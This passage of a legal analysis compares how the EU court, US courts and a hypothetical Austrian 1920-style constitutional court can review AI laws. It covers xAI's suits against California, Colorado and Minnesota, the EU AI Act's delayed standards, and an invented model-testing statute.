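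The 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code of practice by implementing act, which would have been a better target for judicial review. According to its preamble, codes have "limited legal effect", so formal approval is unnecessary. Article 53 still refers to an "approved code of practice", although the approval procedure no longer exists. The Commission can still replace an inadequate code with common rules in an implementing act, which the courts could review.

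A member state or the European Parliament can also challenge a harmonised standard outside the courts, by formally objecting that it does not meet the law's requirements. The Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's listing.

Once the two-month deadline for direct actions has passed, a challenge to the Act's validity has to arise within another case. A national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice at any time, as in the data retention case. But only the Commission enforces the duties for general-purpose models, so no Austrian authority will issue a decision that a developer could contest in an Austrian court. A private lawsuit, such as one between a developer and a customer, could raise the question instead.

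A developer that challenges a fine can also plead under Article 277 that the rule behind it is invalid. If the court agrees, it refuses to apply the rule in that case and sets aside the fine. The rule formally stays in force, whereas an Austrian-style court would have annulled it for everyone.

The EU court has defended its strict test for private parties by pointing to these indirect routes. In 2002 it refused to relax the test, holding that national legal systems must provide ways to question an EU act and that changing the test would require a treaty amendment. This defence is weak for the developer duties because the national route hardly exists. To get a ruling, a company may have to refuse to comply and risk a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover. Austria's constitutional court, by contrast, does not expect applicants to break the law first.

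National judges also have little power over inspections. For AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, the amendment lets AI Office officials enter business premises, copy records and question staff. If national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge may check that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge cannot question the need for the inspection or demand information from the AI Office's file, because only the EU court can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

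### Cases brought so far

Nobody appears to have brought an action to annul the AI Act, its amendment or the Commission's procedural rules. One likely reason is that the ambassadors of all 27 member states endorsed the Act's text in February 2024, which left no outvoted minority of governments with a motive to continue the dispute in court. Developers had a motive to sue but probably lacked standing.

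The first cases to mention the Act came from national courts and concern its meaning. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) identifies two references about Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. Smith thinks neither can succeed under Article 86 for now.

Cases about the AI Act that national courts refer to the EU Court of Justice can involve software far from the frontier of AI. In one, a telecoms company sued a Bulgarian customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that the company's automated fee calculation fell under Article 86. According to the law firm Covington, the Sofia District Court referred 17 questions to the Court of Justice in November 2024. In January 2026 the legal news service MLex reported another Bulgarian reference, which concerns whether software that simulates road accidents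 from data entered by an expert is a "high-risk AI system".

In July 2025, Tiemo Wölken, a member of the European Parliament, announced a lawsuit against the European Commission after it had withdrawn its proposal for a directive on liability for AI. Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive* describes the dispute as one about transparency. Wölken had asked for documents on the withdrawal, so the case does not concern the validity of the AI Act.

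The social network X has shown how a developer might contest a fine. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X, Elon Musk and xAI Holdings each brought an action in the General Court on 16 February 2026, according to Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*. If the Commission notified them on the day of the decision, 16 February was the last day they could file.

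In *Case T-120/26* (EUR-Lex, 2026), xAI Holdings makes eight legal arguments and asks the court to annul the decision, or at least to annul all or part of the fines. An AI developer could ask for the same, but it would risk a larger fine, because *Article 101* (European Commission) allows the EU court to cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a model developer.

### Late standards and a late code

The documents that should tell developers how to comply have repeatedly appeared after their deadlines.

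| Document | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late |
| Standard on quality management for high-risk systems | 30 April 2025 | Adopted on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months late |
| Other standards for high-risk systems | 30 April 2025 | None in force under the Act |
| Standards for general-purpose models | None | None in force, and perhaps none until 2030 or later |

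The code went through three public drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out only 23 days before the duties took effect, and no revised version appears to have been published since.

The missing standards were one reason for the 2026 amendment, according to the Commission's proposal, published by the Council of the European Union. The amendment delayed the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and law enforcement by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

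The Commission proposed that the duties apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Commission's plan would have made the timing of a legal duty depend partly on the progress of private standards committees. Fixed dates leave the timing to the legislature, although it postponed the original dates because the committees were late.

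These delays make it hard to time a legal challenge. The Court of Justice took about 16 months to decide the data retention reference, as long as the postponement for the first group of high-risk systems. It could spend that time on a clause that the legislature was already rewriting. That risk is lower for a case about the duties for general-purpose models, because the amendment did not change them, but the code that explains them could change before judgment.

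### How far the EU court resembles Kelsen's design

The EU court shares the central feature of the 1920 design, in that only it can invalidate the laws it reviews. It also began with a similar task, keeping the Union and its member states within their powers as Kelsen's court did for a federation and its Länder. In both systems, governments can request abstract review, and private disputes can reach the court through other cases.

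The EU's rules on challenges by governments are broader in one respect than Austria's were in 1920. Austria's federal government could not challenge a federal statute, whereas the Commission can challenge a regulation that it proposed itself. In October 2000 Germany, which had been outvoted, persuaded the Court of Justice to annul a directive banning most tobacco advertising. The judges found that the ban went beyond the EU's power to harmonise the internal market, on which most of the AI Act also rests. The court has rejected most similar challenges since then, so the precedent gives opponents of the Act only modest hope.

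The treaties allow a limited form of Kelsen's challenge by a parliamentary minority. A national parliament can have its government bring an action claiming that the EU regulated something the member states could have handled adequately themselves. In Germany a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force such a case, and in France 60 deputies or 60 senators can. They cannot raise fundamental rights complaints in these cases, and the two-month limit applies to them too. Outvoted members of the European Parliament have no equivalent right.

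The first difference from Kelsen's model is the EU court's other work. *Judicial activities*, published by the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how the court also hears actions against member states that break EU law and can impose financial penalties on them. It also interprets EU law for national courts, and the Bulgarian judges have asked it only for that. The EU court is therefore closer to a supreme court for EU law than to a specialised constitutional court. It cannot open a review of a regulation on its own initiative, although it can raise certain defects itself in a pending case.

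Kelsen also wanted annulment to apply only to the future. An EU act that the court annuls is normally void from the start, but the judges can preserve some of its effects. In 2008 they annulled a regulation that froze a suspect's assets but left it in force for up to three months so that the Council could correct the procedure. This resembles delayed annulment in Austria. The court can also set a new amount for a fine, which goes beyond the role of a negative legislator.

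The appointment of judges differs most from what Kelsen wanted. The governments of the member states choose EU judges by common agreement for renewable six-year terms, after a panel of senior lawyers has assessed the candidates. Kelsen wanted judges who did not owe their seats to the executive, and the first judges of Austria's constitutional court served for life. An EU judge who wants another term depends on a national government, but the court does not publish individual votes, so it is harder to punish a judge for a ruling.

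For AI law, access to the court matters more than any of these differences. Kelsen suggested that a constitution might bar challenges after three to five years, but the EU bars direct challenges after two months. In that period, no one was both willing and entitled to challenge the AI Act. The Czechoslovak court of 1920 stayed idle for a similar reason. The EU court hears many other cases and can still review the Act through a later one, but a developer will probably have to receive a fine or an order from the Commission first.

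## American court challenges to AI laws, 2024–2026

An American company can ask a judge to block a law before it takes effect, whereas an AI developer in the EU will probably have to wait for a fine or an order before it can challenge one. In 1942, Kelsen compared the Austrian court with American practice and warned that if any court could refuse to apply a statute, courts could contradict each other about it, and nobody could be sure whether it was valid while lawsuits were pending.

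### Kelsen's comparison of 1942

Kelsen's example of this uncertainty was the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, which many owners of power companies ignored while they challenged it in court. The Attorney General ordered prosecutors not to charge them, and other officials also made concessions. The Act required the owners to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and on 9 October 1935 the Commission let them do so while reserving their constitutional rights. On 21 November the Postmaster General let unregistered companies keep using the mail until the Supreme Court had ruled. The Court upheld the registration duty in March 1938, two and a half years after Congress passed the Act.

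Kelsen objected that a lawsuit by itself neither invalidates nor confirms a statute. Yet merely because the companies had sued, their opinion of the Act had affected whether it applied to them. He called the result a "period of doubt and uncertainty".

Kelsen worried less about contradictory rulings in the United States than he had in Austria, because American ordinary courts have the last word on administrative orders and follow the Supreme Court. He conceded that when the Supreme Court refuses to apply a statute, this has "practically almost the same effect as general annulment". Some danger of contradiction remained, because the Court can change its mind on constitutional questions, and a lower court's final judgment stands even if the Supreme Court later takes the opposite view of the same statute.

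Kelsen also criticised American review for depending on private interests. A court examines a statute only when a party claims to be harmed by it, and that party's interests may differ from the public's.

### The main challenges

Congress has passed no general AI law, so the important cases concern state laws.

| State law | Claimant | Main grounds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
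| California AB 2839: ban on deceptive election content | Christopher Kohls, September 2024, and others | Free speech, vagueness | Blocked in October 2024, struck down on 29 August 2025 |
| California AB 2655: removal of election deepfakes by platforms | Kohls, X Corp. and others | Conflict with federal law, free speech | Struck down on 5 August 2025; appeal pending |
| California AB 2013: summaries of training data | xAI, 29 December 2025 | Compelled speech, vagueness, taking of trade secrets | Injunction refused on 4 March 2026; appeal argued on 18 November |
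| Colorado SB 24-205: algorithmic discrimination | xAI, 9 April 2026, joined by the Justice Department | Free speech, equal protection | Enforcement paused on 27 April; legislature replaced the law in May |
| Minnesota HF 1606: ban on "nudification" technology | xAI, 27 July 2026 | Free speech | Injunction refused on 4 September; xAI appealed |

### Election deepfakes in California

AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing, with malice, election communications that contained certain deceptive content. The ban covered the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, the 60 days after it. It took effect when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 17 September 2024, seven weeks before a presidential election. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, Kohls sued the same day. He makes satirical videos about politicians. In one, a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then the Democratic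 candidate, talks about being the "ultimate diversity hire".

Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento blocked almost all of the law about two weeks later. The ruling left California without a broad ban on passing off AI clones of a candidate's image or voice as real, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

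Mendez gave his final rulings in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025), AB 2655 would have made social media platforms remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Mendez struck it down because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

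Kelsen's court could not have used that ground, because federal and Land statutes had equal rank in Austria. It would have had to ask whether the constitution had empowered the federal or the Land legislature to regulate the subject.

A judge struck down AB 2839, California's deepfake law, on free speech grounds. Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025) quotes his finding that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. He also found it too vague and held that no part of it could survive separately, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case page by HLLI, the law institute that represents Kohls.

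California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, on 19 September 2025. HLLI reports that both sides had filed briefs on AB 2655 by March 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

These rulings do not affect other states' laws. Ten days after suing California, Kohls filed a similar suit in Minnesota with Mary Franson, a state legislator. The judge refused an injunction in January 2025, partly because Franson had waited more than a year to sue. A federal court has blocked parts of Montana's law on election deepfakes, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, which counts dozens of states with similar rules. Because the statutes differ, the rulings do not strictly contradict each other, but someone who posts one video nationwide can still face a different legal outcome in each state.

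### xAI's three lawsuits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, first sued over California's AB 2013, three days before the law took effect. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data that covers 12 topics. These include who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The EU's AI Act contains a similar duty.

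Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI's complaint called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) sets out both sides' arguments on appeal. xAI says that California is forcing it to speak, and that even a partial list of sources would tell rivals which data to collect. California replies that the summaries are factual product information, which the state may require more easily than other speech. It adds that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish.

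Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. He thought that the summaries were probably commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly, and that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He did not rule that the law was constitutional, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses. He then paused the case pending xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit. When the appeals court heard the case in November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI.

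After almost a year, no court has decided whether AB 2013 is constitutional. But developers have responded differently from the holding companies of 1935. OpenAI and xAI have published summaries, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a background page by a group that supports the law, also names Anthropic among the companies working to comply. One reason may be that a general summary takes little work to write, whereas the 1935 Act threatened to break up the companies it covered. The remaining doubt is mostly about how much detail the state can demand.

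xAI's Minnesota case turned on timing. HF 1606 bans technology that adds realistic nudity to pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI asked for emergency relief three days before the law took effect and nearly three months after the governor had signed it. The judge refused an injunction mainly because of this delay and did not assess whether xAI was likely to win on free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The state can fine companies while the case continues, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported. But xAI lost only temporary protection by waiting. In the EU, a company that waited so long would have missed the deadline for a direct challenge.

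The Colorado case comes closest to Kelsen's example. SB 24-205, passed in 2024, would have required developers to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, education, housing and health care. xAI sued, arguing that this would force developers to build the state's preferred views into their systems (Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026)). On 27 April 2026 the court paused the case. It also barred the state from enforcing the law over conduct that occurs before a ruling on an injunction or within two weeks after it. xAI had not yet requested the injunction and does not have to do so until Colorado has issued final rules under the law.

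Lawyers and journalists describe the pause in enforcing Colorado's AI Act differently. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) say in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that it protects only xAI, whereas Mills (2026) writes in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement of the statute is suspended. If the pause protects only xAI, the company has an exemption that its competitors lack.

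In May 2026 Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, published by EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, says the replacement drops many of the provisions xAI had attacked, so the court may never need to rule on them. The state's attorney general scheduled a hearing on the new rules for 26 October, and xAI does not appear to have filed its motion since then.

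### The federal campaign against state laws

The Justice Department moved to join xAI's Colorado suit on 24 April. It made its own argument that the law violated the constitution's guarantee of equal protection, both by requiring companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race or sex and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the department had never before intervened against a state's AI rules.

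The intervention followed an executive order of 11 December 2025, in which President Donald Trump directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* dates the task force's creation to 9 January 2026. Its sole task is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, for instance because they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In the founding memo, the department criticized a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Colorado's law appears to be the only one the department has challenged in court so far.

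The order does not override any state law. State rules stay in force until a court blocks them or Congress passes a law that displaces them (JD Supra, *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*). Congress has been reluctant to pass one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported a bipartisan House proposal in June 2026, which Congress has not enacted. In late November EPIC was still arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

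Under Austria's 1920 rules, the federal government could have asked the constitutional court to annul Colorado's law on any constitutional ground as soon as it took effect, without needing xAI's lawsuit or a task force. Each state would have had the same right against a federal law that displaced its AI rules. Kelsen noted in 1942 that the American federal government could sue a state over a state statute, but a state could challenge a federal statute only indirectly, by suing a federal official. States sue federal agencies far more often today, but they still have to show that the federal measure harms them.

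### The test for attacking a whole statute

An American claimant can argue that a law is unconstitutional as applied to them, or bring a facial challenge, which argues that the whole law is invalid. A facial challenge comes closest to abstract review. In Moody v. NetChoice, decided on 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court clarified how much a claimant must prove in a facial challenge.

Moody v. NetChoice concerned 2021 laws in which Florida and Texas limited how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged both. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law because it considered choosing which posts to show to be protected speech. Another upheld the Texas law because it decided that such choices were not protected speech. The rulings came close to the contradiction Kelsen had feared, although they involved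 two different statutes. The Supreme Court took almost two years to address the conflict.

The Court set aside both rulings because neither appeals court had examined everything the laws covered. Normally, a facial challenge succeeds only if the law has no valid application. In free speech cases, it can succeed if the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A court therefore has to work out which activities and companies the law covers, decide which applications violate free speech, and weigh them against the rest. The lower courts had concentrated on feeds such as Facebook's. The justices wanted to know whether the laws also covered services such as direct messages, payment apps and online marketplaces, and how they affected each.

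AB 2839 failed this test. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Mendez blocked the law after finding few legitimate applications beside the many that restricted protected speech. A broad duty on developers is harder to challenge. AB 2013 has no size threshold, so it covers both xAI and a small firm that retrains somebody else's model and has no secrets to protect. If publishing the required training-data summaries is harmless for most developers, a challenge to the whole law could fail even if xAI's own secrets deserve protection. xAI could still win an exemption for itself.

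A court conducting abstract review does not have to weigh good applications against bad ones in this way. In August 2026, France's Constitutional Council rejected the social media ban for children partly because it covered services such as hobby forums, without asking whether the ban was justified for most of the platforms it covered. Abstract review therefore makes a badly drafted law easier to defeat, and the challenger needs much less evidence about the industry. This is a weakness when judges need that evidence, for example to know what a disclosure would reveal to a competitor.

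A successful facial challenge may also achieve less than an annulment. In Trump v. CASA (June 2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people outside the case. Other developers may have to bring their own suits, join a class action or rely on a trade association, unless a higher court's precedent settles the matter.

### One court or many

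A single constitutional court would have done little about the patchwork of state laws that the Justice Department complains of, because legislatures created it. State legislatures considered 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacted 280, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures in *The 2026 AI & Tech Policy Review* (Niparko, 2026). If the court annulled one state's law, the others would remain. But it could settle for the whole country whether a summary of training data is commercial speech, while the Ninth Circuit's answer will bind federal courts only in its own region.

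Kelsen's fear of contradictory rulings on the same statute has not come true for these state AI laws. Most challenges to a state's law go to federal judges in that state, and appeals from those judges go to the same appeals court. Contradictory rulings would be more likely with a federal AI statute, because developers could challenge it in many districts at once.

These cases better support Kelsen's concern about delay. AB 2013 has been in force for 11 months without a final ruling, and Colorado replaced its law before any court issued one. But the 1920 design would have produced an earlier ruling only if a government had asked for it. Colorado passed its law in May 2024, and the Justice Department did not challenge it until April 2026, under a different president. A federal right of challenge might well have gone unused for most of that time.

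American courts can also act faster for the person affected. Mendez blocked AB 2839 before the election it was meant to govern, using Kohls's videos to assess how the ban affected satire. Under Austria's 1920 rules, Kohls could not have challenged the ban directly, and it would have applied until an annulment took effect. However, a judge who decides in two weeks works from a limited record, and companies cannot always count on an injunction, as xAI found in California and Minnesota.

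All of these claimants wanted less regulation, which supports Kelsen's complaint about private interests. Supporters of AB 2013 could take part only by filing amicus briefs. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes one such brief, which argues that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems. Nobody can use these procedures to argue that the law's 12 disclosure topics are too few. The 1920 court could not have added topics either, because as a negative legislator it could annul laws but not extend them.

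Having many courts does help when a judge makes a mistake. If a single constitutional court wrongly annulled a type of AI duty, every legislature in the country would have to follow its reasoning until the court overruled itself or somebody amended the constitution. If Mendez was wrong about AB 2655, the Ninth Circuit can still reverse him, and in the meantime other states can defend their own laws before other judges. A reversal would come too late for the November 2026 election, which California held without either of its deepfake laws.

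## A duty on AI developers taken through the 1920 rules

No court of the 1920 type appears to have ruled on a general duty to test AI models, so this case is invented. In it, a country outside the EU has Austria's constitution exactly as the National Assembly adopted it in 1920. Its federal parliament passes a Model Testing Act, which requires developers to test "powerful models" for "serious risks" before release. The trade ministry can fine developers who do not.

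The ministry's ordinance defines a powerful model as one trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act. It also requires developers to run the tests in "the current edition" of a standard that a private institute revises every July. Real proposals divide the work similarly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, for example, recommends that parliament leave most thresholds, evaluation metrics and reporting formats to specialised authorities.

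### Who could challenge each layer

Any Land government could ask the Constitutional Court to annul the Act, the ordinance or both, without showing that either had harmed the Land. The federal government could not challenge either, because both are federal rules.

An ordinary judge would have to apply the Act but could refer the ordinance to the Constitutional Court, which could lead to review of the Act itself. Suppose a hospital sues a developer for delivering an untested model, and the judge doubts that the ministry had the power to set the threshold. The judge suspends the lawsuit and refers the ordinance. If the Court then doubts the Act as well, it can review the Act on its own initiative, as it did with Vienna's caretakers act in 1922. If the Act had set the threshold, the judge would have had no ordinance to refer.

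Nobody could challenge the private institute's standard, because Article 139 covers only ordinances of federal and Land authorities. A challenger could attack the ministry's instruction to follow the standard, but not an individual test.

If no government wants to bring a case and no judge has doubts, a developer needs an official decision against it before it can go to the Constitutional Court. It could release a model without the required tests, receive a fine, exhaust its administrative appeals and then complain to the Court under Article 144. The Court would still decide for itself whether to examine the Act.

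Recent Austrian figures suggest that a statute might rarely reach the court under these rules. The Verfassungsgerichtshof's report on 2024 covers 356 reviews of general rules. Other courts requested 129 of them, parties to lawsuits 117 and individuals 82. The court opened 17 itself, and ten came from all other applicants, including governments and parliamentary minorities. In 1920, only governments and the court itself could start the review of a statute, and they account for at most 27 of the 356.

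### What the court could decide from the text

A Land that challenged the Act would probably begin with the division of powers. Article 10 lists the federal subjects, and Article 15 leaves the rest to the Länder. This division took effect only in 1925 but is assumed to apply here. The list includes trade and industry, steam boilers and safety measures for electrical equipment, so the federal side would present model testing as another industrial safety rule. The Land could reply that the Act protects the public at large, and that public peace, order and safety became federal subjects only in 1929. The judges could settle this without knowing how a model works. But both classifications are defensible, so the judges would have a choice, as Kelsen admitted to his colleagues that they had when they classified a law on power lines.

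Article 18 provides a second ground for challenge because it requires all administration to rest on statute. A challenger would argue that "powerful" and "serious" set the ministry no real limits. Whether a phrase limits an official is also a legal question. The ministry would have a better chance under the 1920 text, which allowed ordinances "within the framework of" statutes, than after a 1925 amendment changed this to "on the basis of" statutes.

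A challenge based on rights would be weaker. Article 7 guarantees equality before the law to federal citizens, so a foreign developer might not be able to invoke it. The 1867 list of rights protects property, but Kelsen thought a constitutional freedom placed no legal limit on statutes if the constitution let ordinary statutes restrict it. The judges who upheld rent control in 1928 would probably have upheld a testing duty too.

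The court would need experts to resolve factual disputes. Judges cannot tell from the ordinance whether a threshold of 10^25 operations separates dangerous models from harmless ones, or whether a smaller model with better training data can do as much damage. They also cannot tell whether the tests detect the intended risks, or whether a cheaper test would work as well. A challenger who can choose between arguments should therefore start with powers and Article 18.

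### What annulment would leave behind

Suppose the court finds only the ordinance unlawful. The annulment would take effect on publication, because the 1920 text allowed no delay for ordinances. The Act would still require developers to test "powerful models", but nobody could say which models those were until the ministry issued a new ordinance. In 1929, Parliament allowed the annulment of an ordinance to be delayed by up to six months.

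Annulling the Act would deprive the ordinance of its statutory basis. The 1920 text did not say that an ordinance automatically lapsed with its statute, so a careful Land would challenge both. The standard would survive, but the law would no longer require developers to follow it. The institute could still publish its next edition, and a hospital could still insist on the tests in its contracts.

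If the court delayed the annulment, the duty would continue until the deadline. Because the ordinance refers to the current edition, developers would have to adapt their tests to any new edition the institute published in the meantime, even though the court had already found the Act unconstitutional.

### How many editions would pass

The length of the dispute depends on who starts it. The timeline below rests on these assumptions:

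- The Constitutional Court needs 12 months and annuls the Act under Article 18. Austria's court averaged 79 days per case in its report on 2024, but asylum cases made up 72% of its complaints. It decided a 2024 case about a ban on cryopreservation, the freezing of living cells, on 6 October 2025, according to the Corte costituzionale.
- The ministry takes six months to impose a fine, and appeals take another six. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, averaged 5.5 months for the cases it closed in 2024.
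- The court grants the maximum delay of six months.
- Parliament takes eight months to replace the Act, about as long as the EU took to amend its AI Act in 2026.
- The institute publishes each new edition on 1 July.

| Event | A Land challenges the Act | A developer breaks it and complains |
|---|---|---|
| Act and ordinance take effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Dispute begins | 1 April 2027: Land applies to the court | 1 April 2027: developer releases an untested model |
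| Ministry imposes a fine | – | 1 October 2027 |
| Appeals end and developer complains to the court | – | 1 April 2028 |
| Court annuls the Act | 1 April 2028 | 1 April 2029 |
| Act lapses | 1 October 2028 | 1 October 2029 |
| Replacement takes effect | 1 December 2028 | 1 December 2029 |
| New editions since the dispute began | 2 | 3 |

A different publication month could lower each count by one, but the court's speed matters more. If the court took three years to rule, about as long as Germany's constitutional court took to decide its case on police data analysis, four editions would pass after a Land's challenge and five after a developer's breach.

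In both columns, the Act lapses two months before its replacement is ready, and a developer could release any model in that gap without testing it. The developer that paid for the case might gain nothing, because if the judges decided its complaint before the Act lapsed, they would have to apply the Act and uphold the fine.

The ministry could also make its ordinance much harder to review by naming the edition of July 2026 instead of "the current edition". It would have to issue a new ordinance every July to keep the tests up to date, so a court that needed 12 months would always rule on an ordinance that the ministry had already replaced. The 1920 text made no provision for this. Kelsen argued that an expired rule may still need a ruling, because authorities go on applying it to earlier events. The 1925 amendment allowed the court to declare an expired ordinance unlawful, but only when another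 court had referred it, not when a Land had challenged it.

The ordinance in the example avoids this problem because its wording never changes. But Austria's court later banned dynamic references, which adopt another lawmaker's rules as they change over time. A ministry that obeys the ban by naming a fixed edition can update its ordinance before the court rules on it.

### An excessive duty, a weak duty and an ignored duty

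A developer that thinks the duty excessive but obeys it could not bring a case under the 1920 rules. It would receive no adverse decision, so it could not complain under Article 144. It would have to persuade a Land to bring one, perhaps a Land where it employs many people. Parliament could make it easier for developers to complain without amending the constitution. The Act could let them ask the ministry for a formal ruling on whether a model needs testing, and they could contest an unfavourable ruling without breaking the law.

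Citizens who think the duty too weak would have no such decision to contest. Even if they persuaded a Land to bring a challenge, it could backfire. Suppose the Act exempted models built for the army, and the Land argued that the exemption was unconstitutional. The 1920 text provided only for annulling "a statute", so the court might abolish the whole testing duty if the Land won. If the weakness was in the tests themselves, the court could not hear the complaint.

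If a developer ignores the duty, the ministry is responsible for enforcing it. The Constitutional Court would become involved only if the developer contested its fine. If the ministry did nothing, the nearest remedy would be Article 142, under which the Nationalrat could charge a minister before the court with culpably breaking the law. The minister's own supporters would normally have to vote for the charge, and a conviction would remove the minister from office without getting the model tested.

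### Which repairs would help

Kelsen's unused proposals and the later Austrian reforms would change this case in different ways if the country added them one at a time.

| Addition | What it would repair | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge by a parliamentary minority (proposed 1929, adopted 1975) | Outvoted members could attack the Act if no Land did | Members who support the Act would not sue |
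| Constitutional advocate (proposed 1929) | An official would have a duty to challenge an unlawful Act or ordinance | The advocate might see nothing unlawful |
| Referral of statutes by other courts (adopted in stages from 1929) | A judge could refer the Act itself | A developer that obeys would have no lawsuit |
| Annulment of part of a statute (1925) | The court could remove an exemption and keep the duty | It could not write a stricter duty |
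| Longer delay (one year from 1929, now 18 months) | Parliament could replace the Act before it lapsed | The unconstitutional duty could last longer |
| Exemption of the original case from the delay | The developer that won would escape its fine | Other developers would still have to obey |
| Individual application (1975) | A developer could sue without breaking the Act | Citizens who want stricter rules could not sue |
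| Application by a party to a lawsuit (2015) | A developer fined by a criminal court could apply without the judge's agreement | A developer that obeys would still need another route |

The individual application would help developers most. A company could apply on 1 April 2027, the same day as the Land in the timeline, and win a year earlier than if it had waited for a fine. It would have to challenge the Act and the ordinance together, since only the ordinance shows which models the duty covers.

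Kelsen's proposal to let the court revive an earlier law would not help, because the Model Testing Act is the country's first law on the subject. His suggested time limit on challenges would not help either, and could do harm. With a limit of three years, nobody could challenge the Act or the ordinance after 1 January 2030. If the July 2030 edition then added a ruinously expensive test, nobody could challenge the clause that made it compulsory, because the clause's wording had not changed since 2027.

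None of the reforms in the table would let citizens who want stricter tests bring their own case. A climate case shows why even the individual application would not help people who fear a general danger. A man named Müllner challenged tax benefits for companies that he thought harmed the climate. The European Court of Human Rights' *Notification to Government of the Muellner v. Austria application concerning the environment* reports that Austria's Constitutional Court rejected his application on 30 September 2020 because the provisions were not addressed to him. They also did not affect his legal interests, since he had said he travelled by train and not by plane.

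Müllner took the case to the European Court of Human Rights in 2021. In June 2026, Verfassungsblog's *Key Implications of the Next ECHR Climate Case, Müllner v. Austria* (2026) still described it as a possible next major test for the court. Other Austrians lost there in December 2025 after a minister had refused to ban the sale of fossil fuels. The court's *Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria* (2025) explains that the three individual applicants had not shown that climate change affected them personally. Citizens worried about an untested AI model would find it even harder to show that the model affected them personally.

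A popular action, which lets anyone challenge a law, would admit people who have no other route to the court, although Kelsen opposed it. Bavaria has one, and the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Jahresbilanz 2025* puts its long-run success rate at 9%. That low rate partly supports Kelsen's worry about weak cases, but it also means that people with no other route have won about one case in eleven. In the invented case, a popular action would let citizens challenge an exemption but would not let the court order better tests.

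### Would a specialised AI court do better?

Even with every addition in the table, the judges could not review the standard's content directly and would have no technical expertise of their own. Several authors have proposed special bodies for AI disputes, but none of the proposals discussed here includes a power to annul statutes.

Dominguez Braswell (2025), in *Law at the speed of innovation*, suggests a tribunal whose members would learn how AI systems work and where they fail. The author, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, points to the American commission that decides employers' disputes over workplace safety citations but neither makes nor enforces the rules. A tribunal for AI could also hear private disputes if both sides agreed, or answer technical questions from ordinary courts without binding them.

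The tribunal's power to answer technical questions fits the invented case best. The Constitutional Court could ask it whether computing power is a sensible measure of risk, then decide for itself whether the ordinance complied with the Act. If the answer took three months, the replacement in the Land's case would move to March 2029, before the next edition. But the tribunal would draw on the same small pool of experts as the court, and its members might disagree.

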